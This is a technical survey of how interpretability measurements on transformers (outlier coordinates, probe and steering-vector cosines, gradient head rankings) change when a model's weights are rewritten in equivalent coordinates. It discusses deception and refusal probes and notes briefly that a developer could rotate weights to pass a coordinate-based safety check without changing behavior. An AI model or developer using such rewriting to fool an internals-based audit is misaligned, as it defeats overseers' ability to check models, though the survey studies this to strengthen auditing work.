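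Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient g and v of g², and subtracts ηm/√v from the weight, where η is the learning rate (a tiny constant is also added to the denominator). On the first step, m equals g and v equals g², so every weight moves by η and only the sign of its gradient matters.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step is then proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the network by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (−0.71, 4.95) and the step becomes proportional to (−1, 1). Rotated back, that step is (0, 1.41), which points in a different direction from (1, 1). Gradient descent would move along (3, 4) in the original coordinates in both cases.

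Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that the cause is the squaring, because squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Signed permutations are the exceptions, because reordering coordinates doesn't affect their squares and squaring removes the signs. Sweeney found the same group for RMSNorm with explicit gains. The reason is similar, since Adam and the gains both act on one coordinate at a time.

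Singh tested the effect in a small transformer trained on modular addition. Two copies started with the same function, but one had the queries and keys in each head rotated relative to the other's. They saw the same data in the same order. Under Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than those of copies that differed only by a perturbation of one part in ten million. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights, which no change of query and key coordinates can alter, were 56% apart. Copies trained with gradient descent diverged no more than the perturbed ones. So the choice of coordinates before training can affect which function Adam finds, even though it doesn't affect what a finished network can compute.

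Adam also seems to benefit from the usual coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trains transformers worse after random rotations of parameter space, although some structured rotations do no harm.

None of this explains why a few coordinates grow so large. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), a study of small transformers, suggests that the residual stream vector at the start-of-text token keeps growing partly because Adam turns shrinking gradients into steps of constant size. This doesn't explain the growth at other tokens.

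### What happens without Adam

A small 2024 experiment tested the optimizer's effect directly by changing it and keeping everything else the same. It used a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under gradient descent with momentum, whose updates also don't depend on how the coordinates are rotated, though training then took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

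Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a larger comparison on 130-million-parameter models. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step there and rotates the step back. The steps remain adaptive, but along different axes. Except where marked in the table, the models use a single normalization scale and a modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

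| Training | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam, one gain per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |

The third row is good evidence that Adam's choice of axes matters, because OrthoAdam removes the outliers with almost no loss in performance. But the last two rows show that the architecture can bring them back, so Adam is not the only cause.

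Results at larger scale are consistent with this. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used Muon, an optimizer that factors the gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ and steps along UVᵀ. If the gradient is rotated to UΣVᵀQ, the step rotates with it to UVᵀQ. In 1.4-billion-parameter models, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon alone. It fell to 0.04 only when the team also used a single normalization scale and added learned projections next to the embeddings. However, the "Muon alone" run still used Adam for the embeddings, so it doesn't show what would happen without Adam.

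Outliers may become less common as optimizers change. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) describes Muon and several other recent optimizers as taking steps in a rotated coordinate system computed from the gradient. The paper's own optimizer of this kind trained models with up to 8 billion active parameters 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as a standard version of Adam. But developers often keep Adam for the embeddings and the output matrix, so a model trained "with Muon" may still have special coordinates.

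### Do ordinary coordinates mean anything?

A coordinate can be special without being large. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked whether different models use similar axes. They ran 12 models on 627 sentences, matched each coordinate in one model with the most correlated coordinate in another, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. The best rotation they could find gave much higher correlations than the original axes, so most of what the models share doesn't line up with single coordinates.

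In a separate set of models, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during it. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be responsible, perhaps by letting a stream coordinate take most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so behave like them. Reading single coordinates of the stream works only slightly better than reading random directions, so it is a weak basis for a safety claim.

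### The file and the function

Engineers routinely remove outliers when they compress models. To store activations in 4 bits, they round each number to one of 16 levels. If most values lie between −1 and 1 but one is 20, levels that cover the whole range are almost 3 apart, and nearly all the ordinary values round to the same number. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by rotating the stream with a matrix that spreads each coordinate's value evenly across all the coordinates. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, an outlier of 20 then changes each one by only about 0.3. The method also adjusts the weights to compensate for the rotation, so the model's outputs are unchanged before rounding.

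For the MLP neurons, where the weights can't absorb a rotation, QuaRot adds an extra operation while the model runs.

"Coordinate 138 is 20 times larger than the rest" can therefore be true of one file of weights and false of another that computes the same function. It is a fact about the trained weights and how developers produced them. After the rotation, the stream still has an equally large component along one direction, but that direction is no longer an axis. A claim about the size of that component relative to the length of the stream therefore remains true.

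Directions can also be special because of their role in the computation. In a 2026 forum post, Guda summarizes a preprint, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). Guda removes the readout direction of the token the model is about to predict, then sorts the remaining directions by how much the residual stream varies along them across prompts. In ten models, scrambling the few most variable directions changed the output after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 5.6 for the next group and 22.9 for a random set. All these directions come from the model's own weights and activations, so they rotate with the network.

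This is modest evidence that closeness to the prediction is what matters. The most variable directions carry the most activation, so scrambling them would probably disrupt the output most with or without first removing the prediction direction. Guda acknowledges that the comparison without a prediction direction is not a true control, nor the random set a clean one, and that the scrambling tests cover only one depth. The pattern was also partly reversed in one of the ten models.

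### When a special coordinate can serve as a marker

A special coordinate can still be useful within one lineage, meaning a model and the versions fine-tuned from it, if nobody rewrites the weights. Singh found that copies fine-tuned from the same public GPT-2 weights could be averaged without loss in performance, which suggests that they still shared a coordinate system. A developer could then monitor a particular coordinate, provided somebody had shown that it tracked the property of interest and rechecked this after each update. Kurtosis could also serve as a test, which takes little compute, of whether a file has changed. If a model had strong outliers last week and has none today, somebody may have rotated it.

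The marker fails once a compression tool rotates the model. It also can't be used to compare two separately trained models, because coordinate 138 in one has no particular connection to coordinate 138 in the other. A developer who wanted to pass a coordinate-based check could rotate the weights until the model passed, without changing the model's behavior.

Outlier coordinates are also weak alignment markers because their size alone can't distinguish an honest answer from a deceptive one. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and they suspect that these outliers reflect the optimizer rather than anything in the text.

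## How can one check whether a claim about internals depends on the coordinates?

A compression tool can make the statement "Coordinate 138 is 20 times larger than the rest" false without changing any output, so the statement fails as a claim about a model. Most claims about internals are harder to judge. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of probe on each of three behaviours, including deception. It reports the cosine similarity between every pair of probes and interprets a value near 1 as meaning that two fitting methods found the same direction. That similarity might be a property of the model, or only of one of the many sets of weights that compute the same function.

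One can work out on paper how each step of the analysis changes when the weights change. One can also rewrite the model in different coordinates, repeat the measurement and check whether the result changes.

### The four parts of a claim

Yao and colleagues require a covariant procedure and an invariant conclusion, but neither condition means anything until one has said which changes it covers. Their full test asks for four things:

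1. a group of changes, G, that count as mere redescriptions of the same representation;
2. an object, such as a vector, a line or a subspace, with the rule by which G changes it;
3. a procedure that computes the object from the activations and is covariant under G;
4. a conclusion about the object that is invariant under G.

Yao and colleagues also require G to include every symmetry the architecture has at the reading point. Without this requirement, any claim would pass if G contained only the change that does nothing. A researcher may choose a larger group, which makes the claim stronger because it must hold under more rewritings.

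One example is the claim that two deception probes, both reading the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, have a cosine of 0.9. If we count copies with the RMSNorm gains folded into the weights as the same model, G has to contain all rotations and reflections and one overall scale. The length of a probe doesn't affect the cosine, so we can treat each probe as a line through the origin. None of these changes alters the angle between two lines, so the claim doesn't depend on the coordinates under G.

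The procedure used to find a direction can also depend on the coordinates. The difference between two class averages moves with the activations under any linear change of coordinates, so it is covariant. But many probes come from logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Rotating the activations doesn't affect this penalty, but rescaling them does. If we double all the activations, weights half as large give the same scores, but their penalty falls to a quarter, so the fit can settle on a different direction. Dividing the activations by their typical length before fitting prevents this.

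Some researchers also rescale each coordinate to the same variance before fitting. With a penalty, this makes the fit depend on the axes, so the fitted direction no longer rotates with the network. Two teams could therefore both report a cosine of 0.9 for the same model at the same layer, even though one team's result depends on the choice of coordinates and only the other's is a fact about the model.

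### Probes and steering vectors change in different ways

A computer stores both a probe and a steering vector as a list of d numbers. Researchers often compare the two by cosine, or use one as the other. But a change of coordinates transforms them by different rules.

A steering vector v is something we add to activations. If a rewriting turns every activation h into hM, it turns v into vM. A probe w is something we multiply activations by to get a score, hwᵀ. For the score to stay the same, w has to become wM⁻ᵀ, because

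(hM)(wM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = hMM⁻¹wᵀ = hwᵀ.

If M is a rotation, M⁻ᵀ equals M, so the rules are the same. They differ greatly if M stretches some axes more than others. Stretching an attention head's value space is an exact symmetry as long as the output weights undo it. Suppose this space has two dimensions, the probe and the steering vector are both (1, 1), and we stretch the second axis tenfold.

| | Original | Second axis stretched tenfold |
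|---|---|---|
| Steering vector v | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Probe w | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Product w·v | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine of w and v | 1 | 0.20 |

The product w·v is the amount by which adding v raises the probe's score. It is 2 in both copies, so it carries information about the model. The cosine between w and v falls from 1 to about 0.20, although no output has changed.

Adding the probe's own weights to the activations, as some researchers do, is more of a problem because the effect depends on the coordinates. It means adding (1, 1) in the original copy but (1, 0.1) in the stretched copy, which is (1, 0.01) once we undo the stretch. This moves the activations equally along both axes in the original copy but almost entirely along the first axis in the stretched one, so two copies that behaved identically before steering would behave differently after it.

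Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates is the one that always returns zero. To convert one into the other, we have to choose a way of measuring lengths and angles. The residual stream's symmetries preserve angles, so it makes sense to compare a probe's direction with a steering vector's there. But they don't preserve lengths. If we double the stream, the probe's weights must halve to give the same output, and adding them to the stream has a quarter of its former effect relative to the stream's size.

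In 2023, Li and colleagues steered models toward truthful answers. They set the length of each steering vector separately from its direction, by scaling the direction to length 1 and multiplying it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. Yao and colleagues find that this makes the size of the steering vector consistent under rotations and overall scaling, but using a probe's direction still depends on a choice of geometry.

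*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) raises a similar objection to adding a probe's weights to an activation. The addition is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean, and otherwise it may change concepts the researcher meant to leave alone. The paper proposes doing the addition in the space that probes belong to, and shows that this disturbs other concepts as little as possible.

### Which measurements survive which changes

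Yao and colleagues sorted common measurements by the largest group of transformations that leaves each one unchanged. Two of these measurements, CCA and CKA, compare two representations of the same inputs, such as those from two layers or two models.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the coordinates in one representation and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Because the weights can take any values, an invertible linear change to either representation changes the weights but not the correlations.

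Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting the average activation from each representation. Let K_ij be the dot product between inputs i and j in one representation and L_ij the dot product between the same inputs in the other. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. Rotations preserve the dot products, and an overall scale cancels in the ratio. Stretching a single axis generally changes the result.

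| Changes allowed, besides shifting all activations by a constant | Measurements that keep their value |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Exact rank; span; whether one subspace contains another; CCA |
| Rotations, reflections and one overall scale | Cosine between two directions; principal angles between subspaces; linear CKA; which inputs are nearest neighbours by distance |
| Rotations and reflections only | Norms and distances; the size of an intervention; reconstruction loss |

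The span is invariant in the sense that it moves with the activations, so whether a direction lies inside it doesn't change. Measurements in the upper rows also remain valid under the changes in the rows below them.

Small differences in definition can move a measurement from one row to another. The exact rank is the number of dimensions the activations occupy, and stretching can't change it. But noise tends to fill every available dimension, so in practice researchers count the dimensions whose variance exceeds a threshold. That count belongs in the middle row if the threshold is relative, such as 1% of the largest variance, and in the bottom row if it is fixed, such as 0.01. The cosine in the table is between two directions, such as two steering vectors. A cosine between two raw activations also depends on where zero is, so shifting all the activations can change it.

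Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated a copy of real activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B by increasing amounts and compared it with the original. The squared distance between the two, which some developers minimize when they train one model to imitate another, rose to about 700,000, while CKA stayed at 1 apart from rounding. This invariance doesn't make CKA a good guide to what a model can do. When Han restored the internals of a deliberately corrupted model until their CKA with the original was about 0.99, the model's perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse.

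### Cosines in the residual stream and among keys

Whether a cosine depends on the coordinates varies with where in the network it is measured. The symmetries of an RMSNorm model's residual stream preserve the cosine between two directions, but the symmetries of an attention head's keys don't, even with rotary embedding, because they can still rescale each rotary plane by a different factor. A cosine between keys can therefore differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function.

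Some models normalize queries and keys before the rotary step, which removes this freedom only if we hold the learned gains fixed. Otherwise we can multiply the query gains in one plane by 10 and divide the key gains in that plane by 10 without changing any attention score. A researcher also can't avoid the problem by counting only rotations, because the group has to include every transformation the architecture allows.

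Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys based on their cosine similarity to one another. Two equivalent copies of a model could discard different tokens. The cosines and norms that KeyDiff's developers use to explain its success can also differ between the copies, even though both perform the same computation. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works.

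It is possible to repair the measurement. Keys affect the output only through attention scores, so Yao and colleagues measure how much the scores would change if one key took the place of another:

d(k₁, k₂)² = the average over queries q of (q·k₁ − q·k₂)².

Suppose the queries (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally common and the keys are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The first query gives scores of 5 and 7, and the second gives 7 and 5. Either way the scores differ by 2, so d is 2. Multiplying the first coordinate of the queries by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of the keys by 10 doesn't change the scores, so d is still 2, but the ordinary distance between the keys falls from 2.83 to 2.01.

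A similar repair works for probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares two probes w_A and w_B by

w_A Σ w_Bᵀ / √(w_A Σ w_Aᵀ · w_B Σ w_Bᵀ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test examples. If the probes change along with the activations, a rewriting leaves every score unchanged, and therefore the correlation too, even if it stretches some axes.

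The paper used this measure to predict how well a truthfulness probe trained in one domain would work in another. The measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which explained as little as 1% in some conditions. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. The ordinary cosine weights all directions equally, including thousands that hardly affect any score because the activations barely vary along them.

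The gain is less surprising than it looks, since the correlation and the AUROC both come from scores on the same test data. The measure also depends on which data one chooses. But in this case the researchers lost nothing by switching to an invariant quantity, and their predictions improved a great deal.

### Why the whole analysis has to pass

Most analyses have several steps. An analysis passes if every step is covariant under G and the final conclusion is invariant. If one step is not covariant, later steps generally can't correct the problem, even if they are sound by themselves.

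SVCCA, a method for comparing networks, depends on the coordinates because of its first step, which keeps only the directions along which each representation varies most. The second step, CCA, gives the same result after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 1, and we keep only the direction with the larger variance, which is coordinate 1. If we stretch coordinate 2 threefold, its variance becomes 9 and we keep coordinate 2 instead. CCA then compares a different signal and cannot recover the discarded one.

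An analysis can be invariant to a change even when one of its steps is not. For example, adding the same vector to every activation changes the cosines between them, but not if we subtract the average activation first. Keeping only the changes that every step tolerates would miss this invariance, so we have to follow each change through the entire analysis.

This includes the final threshold. Karasan might have seen fewer flipped verdicts by refitting the threshold after each rewriting, but a second auditor would receive a fixed threshold.

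An analysis can also switch partway through from studying one object to studying another. Arditi and colleagues estimated one vector as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They added it to activations to induce refusal, and projected it out to prevent refusal. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments as valid, but object to treating them as evidence for the same object, "a single refusal direction", because projecting the vector out depends only on its direction, while adding it also depends on its length.

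The same issue arises when researchers reuse a steering coefficient. Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, scales the vectors for different behaviours to the same length within each layer, but not across layers. Activation addition, a related method, does not rescale its vectors, so their lengths depend on the sampled activations. The same coefficient can therefore change the activations by different amounts in the two methods.

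### Rewriting a model and measuring again

Algebra can show that a measurement may change, but not how much it changes in a trained network or whether the change would affect anyone's decision. To find out, researchers rewrite the model in different coordinates, check that its outputs are the same, and repeat the analysis.

Cain did this with the digit classifier and the small image network. In both networks, the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after the rewriting had a mean Jaccard overlap (the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members in the two sets together) of 0.72. This means the rewriting replaced about 16% of the neighbours, not "roughly 28%" as Cain states. Two sets of ten that share k members have a Jaccard overlap of k/(20 − k), so a value of 0.72 gives k ≈ 8.4.

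Cain also varied how unevenly the rewriting stretched the image network's activations. A pure rotation changed no cosines, as the algebra predicts. When the most stretched direction grew 20 times as much as the least stretched, the average cosine shifted by about 0.08, and 37% of inputs got a different nearest neighbour. Tests on such small networks show that the effect is real, but they don't show how large it would be in a language model.

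Cain suggests agreeing on standard coordinates as one remedy. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. This leaves only a rotation undetermined, and rotations don't change cosines. But whitening can change the activations drastically. In the digit classifier, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and colleagues that whitening can itself make directions nearly perpendicular. If so, finding unrelated concepts at right angles in whitened coordinates is weak evidence that the model learned to separate them.

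### Moving an adapter to a rewritten model

Sweeney ran the opposite kind of test, checking whether tools built for one copy of a model still work on a rewritten copy after being mapped to it. One tool was an adapter, a small set of weight changes stored separately from the model. Sweeney trained adapters to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, rewrote the underlying models with a random signed permutation, and transferred the adapters in several ways. The table gives the accuracies.

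| Model and adapter | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with its adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Rewritten model, no adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Rewritten model, adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Rewritten model, adapter's coordinates reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten model, adapter's coordinates reordered and signs flipped | 0.944 | 0.950 |

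The adapter worked as well as before with the full rule, but the Qwen adapter was useless when the signs were left out. A random signed permutation flips the signs of about half the coordinates, so a vector moved without those flips has a cosine near zero with the correct vector if its length is spread over many coordinates.

Sweeney then moved steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal in TinyLlama to the new coordinates. Their average effects on the output changed by less than 0.00003. But the ten largest coordinates of each vector before and after the change had at most 0.05 entries in common on average, which is about what one would expect from two random sets of ten coordinates out of 2,048. So the claim that a given vector makes the model refuse still held after the change, but a list of "the ten refusal coordinates" was no longer correct.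 When Sweeney mapped such a list for Llama-2 back to the original coordinates, all ten entries matched.

The algebra guarantees these results, so the experiments mainly confirm that the rules are right and that the software applies them correctly. This matters because it is easy to use the wrong rules for a model. Methods for aligning two networks often search only for a reordering of the coordinates. That is correct for LayerNorm models, apart from a single overall sign, but not for the RMSNorm models that are now common.

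An auditor may also receive a rewritten copy without a record of the change. Sweeney shows how to reconstruct a signed permutation by running both copies on the same text and pairing coordinates whose activations are strongly correlated. Pairing has to ignore the sign of the correlation at first, because a sign-flipped coordinate is perfectly anticorrelated with its partner. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this method recovered the whole permutation and every sign. The usual method of pairing by highest positive correlation recovered only about half.

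### Ranking attention heads by their gradients

Researchers often use gradients to judge which parts of a network matter. They treat a head as important if the loss has a large gradient with respect to its weights, and some compression methods remove the heads with the smallest gradients. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) tested whether such rankings stay the same when the network is rewritten in different coordinates.

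Multiply a head's query weights by c and divide its key weights by c. The attention scores stay the same. But the query weights are now c times as large, so a change of a given size has only 1/c of its former effect, and their gradient shrinks by a factor of c. The gradient of the key weights grows by the same factor. If the squared lengths of the two gradients were a and b, the head's squared score becomes

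a/c² + bc².

Suppose one head has a = b = 4 and another has a = b = 1. Their squared scores are 8 and 2. If we rescale the second head with c = 3, its squared score rises to about 9.1, which is higher than the first head's. Kim proves that, as long as no gradient is zero, one can choose scale factors that produce any ranking of the heads, with arbitrarily high scores.

For the main experiment, Kim ran 66 audits on public text classifiers with 12 attention heads per layer. Each audit rescaled either the queries and keys or the values and output weights in one layer, by factors from 0.125 to 10. No prediction changed. Kim compared the three highest-scoring heads before and after rescaling, and the median overlap was 1/3. Two sets of three heads drawn at random from twelve also have a median overlap of 1/3, so under this much rescaling the original top three are little help in predicting the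 new top three. The median was also 1/3 in two GPT-2 models, and 1/2 in TinyLlama.

Kim next ranked all 144 heads of a classifier called ELECTRA at once and removed the 22 with the lowest scores. Before pruning, the original and the rewritten copy made identical predictions, with 95.18% accuracy on movie reviews. After pruning, one had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing. Their lists of removed heads differed in only four heads. One list included every head in the final layer, while the other left out two of them.

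This was the largest gap in 14 such audits. The original weights led to 50.92%, so the rewriting happened to help. Gradient scores from the original weights are therefore no more reliable a guide to what matters than scores from rewritten weights.

The scale factors in these audits are much larger than the imbalances that training leaves behind. In eight public checkpoints that Kim measured, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would be enough to make the paired matrices equally large. The imbalance barely changed during one fine-tuning run that Kim tracked from start to finish. With milder factors, from 0.5 to 2, the top three heads in one classifier overlapped by 79% on average. Pruning still left the two copies of a model trained to recognize paraphrases 17.9 percentage points apart, though the gap was under one point in a similar model trained on movie reviews.

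Even the milder factors are well beyond what Kim found in public checkpoints. Balancing a model's paired matrices rescales them by about as much as they naturally differ, so comparing a model with its balanced copy is the closest thing to a realistic test. In Kim's comparison for the paraphrase model, accuracy after four rounds of pruning the lowest-scoring heads was 89.22% with the original weights and 88.24% with the balanced weights. This is only one case, but it suggests that the danger is modest for an ordinary checkpoint. The danger is greater if another tool has already rescaled the weights, as some compression methods do.

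Kim tried three ways of removing the dependence on scale. The first deletes each head in turn and measures how the outputs change. The second multiplies the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, so that c cancels. The third balances the paired matrices before computing gradients. With each method, both copies gave the same top three heads in all 66 audits. The last two methods handle only scale factors, not the other invertible changes that a head allows. Agreement also doesn't make a ranking useful, since both copies may now lose the same important heads.

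Gradients with respect to the input don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function the network computes. Kim found that rewriting an image classifier left these gradients unchanged, apart from small numerical errors.

Kim recommends repeating any such audit with mild, medium and strong rescaling, and discarding a run if the outputs change by more than rounding error. If a decision changes only under strong rescaling, the score may still be usable, provided everyone agrees on a scale convention and states it with the result. If it changes under mild rescaling, Kim would standardize the scales first or replace the score.

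### But we only have one model

One can object that training produced one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model we have. On this view, it shouldn't matter that the same function could have been written differently.

Yao and colleagues accept this. Their test still allows researchers to report the cosine between two keys, but such a report describes a particular set of weights and the training that produced them, not the function they compute. Anyone who wants to generalize must show that the result holds across random seeds and training runs, which Yao and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

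The objection is strongest for a monitor that runs on one fixed copy. Kim's measurements also give it some support. If training usually leaves paired matrices nearly balanced in size, a quantity that could in principle take any value may in practice take similar values across models. But we can still stretch one axis of a head's key space and shrink another while keeping the overall size of the matrix the same, and Kim's measurements don't show how consistently training sets these relative scales.

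If the developer and the auditor in an audit hold different copies of a network, they can agree to measure only the original file. But the developer can still choose which of many equivalent files to call the original.

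## What does a probe or a steering vector pick out?

A vector that researchers call "the deception direction" can be ambiguous in two ways. First, its entries change if someone rewrites the network in different coordinates, but anyone who knows the change of coordinates can compute the new entries exactly. Second, even with the weights fixed, several directions in the same network may serve the same purpose about equally well, and keeping track of coordinates doesn't tell us which of them is *the* deception direction.

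### What refitting a probe preserves

Suppose we rewrite a network so that every activation h becomes hM, where M is any invertible matrix, and then fit a new linear probe. Every linear probe on the original activations has an exact counterpart on the new ones, and vice versa, so the best accuracy a linear probe can reach on a given dataset stays the same. A claim such as "a linear probe can separate true from false statements here with 98% accuracy" therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates.

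Yao and colleagues point out that a probe fitted with the usual length penalty transforms with the activations only under rotations and reflections. Suppose two coordinates of an attention value are always equal in the training data, so that h = (s, s), and we want a probe whose score is s. The probes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all work, and the penalty selects (½, ½) because it is the shortest. If we stretch the second coordinate tenfold, the activations become (s, 10s), and the shortest probe that works is about (0.01, 0.099). In the original coordinates, this probe is about (0.01, 0.99), so its score depends almost entirely on the second coordinate.

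Both probes fit the training data perfectly, but for a new input with original coordinates (1, −1), the old probe gives 0 and the refitted one gives −0.98. Two auditors with equivalent copies of a model could therefore report the same accuracy and then disagree about a new case.

The residual stream doesn't allow this kind of stretching, but the choice of penalty still matters there. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic-regression probes to the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with different penalties. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. They compared each probe's 30 most heavily weighted features with those of a probe fitted without a penalty. The reported overlaps work out to 23 shared features with a weak penalty, 18 with a stronger one and 4 with the strongest. So even with the model, layer and data fixed, the features a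 probe relies on depend on a setting that hardly affects its training accuracy.

### Features a probe reads and features a model uses

For their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues avoided this problem by using a truth probe from Bürger and colleagues (2024) that has no penalty to set. They gave the model true and false statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar subjects, some of them negated, and told it to give the wrong answer, True or False, for each. To find the probe's direction, they regressed the layer-20 activations on whether each statement was true and whether it was negated, and kept only the part associated with truth. The probe's scores separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

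They then asked which parts of this direction affect the model's answers. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features approximates each activation h as Σ fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The score of a probe w is therefore approximately Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ). They ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, their alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the gap between the logits for "True" and "False" was to a small change in fᵢ. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, well above the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

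Next, they removed groups of 16 features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream, and projected out the whole probe direction for comparison. The model still gave valid True or False answers throughout.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
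| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. The aligned features also accounted for more of the stream's length (13.9% versus 5.7%), so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain why removing them flipped fewer answers.

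Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the model does use that direction, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Selecting features only by their alignment with the direction failed to find the important ones. When the selection also took into account how strongly each feature activates, 16 features had nearly the full effect.

The second method, which measures the contribution fᵢ(w·dᵢ), is preferable because the alignment w·dᵢ alone depends on a convention about the lengths of the directions. If we double a feature's direction dᵢ and halve its strength fᵢ, the autoencoder's output and the contribution stay the same, but the alignment doubles.

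These features may also have little to do with honesty. They seem to push the model toward saying "True" whether or not the statement is true. In a run on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

The gap between groups was also smaller on held-out statements, where features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers and an equal number high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5%. All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a probe for reward hacking in code, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, so they could not use it to explain that probe.

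### Why different steering vectors might be equivalent

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector's effect on behaviour can't reveal which direction represents a concept. If we add αv to an activation, where α is the steering strength, the logits change by approximately

αvJ,

where the matrix J contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Suppose some vector n satisfies nJ = 0. Then (v + n)J = vJ, so v + n steers the model just as v does. The vectors n with this property form the null space of J. If the outputs depended only on the first two of three coordinates, for example, then (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) would have the same effect.

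The algebra is correct, but its importance depends on how large the null space is. In a LayerNorm model, the null space contains at least one direction, since adding the same number to every coordinate of the stream changes nothing. The two models in the paper, from the Llama and Qwen families, use RMSNorm. Their layers carry the old stream forward, and the final matrix produces many more token scores than the stream has coordinates, so nothing obvious forces a large null space. The last normalization step cancels changes in the stream's length, but this accounts for only one direction, which differs from prompt to prompt, and v + n can replace v in general only if n is in the null space for every prompt. The exact null space is therefore probably tiny, and the argument has to rely on directions whose effects are merely small.

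Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations varied noticeably over 200 prompts and treated the rest as the null space, without measuring J. At the middle layer, they found 59 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama and 127 out of 2,048 in Qwen. (These counts imply null spaces of 98.6% and 93.8%, not the 94.1% and 87.3% they report.) But with one activation per prompt, 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 directions, whatever the model. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may also have a large effect. They acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between their estimate and J.

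### How much do the steering experiments show?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each, they computed v as the average difference between activations on 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then steered with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and scored the outputs with classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, roughly what chance alone would produce with 100 independent outputs per vector.

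How surprising this is depends on the length of v, which the paper doesn't give. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by about 6 degrees, so one would expect almost no difference. If v has length 1, the same addition turns it by 45 degrees.

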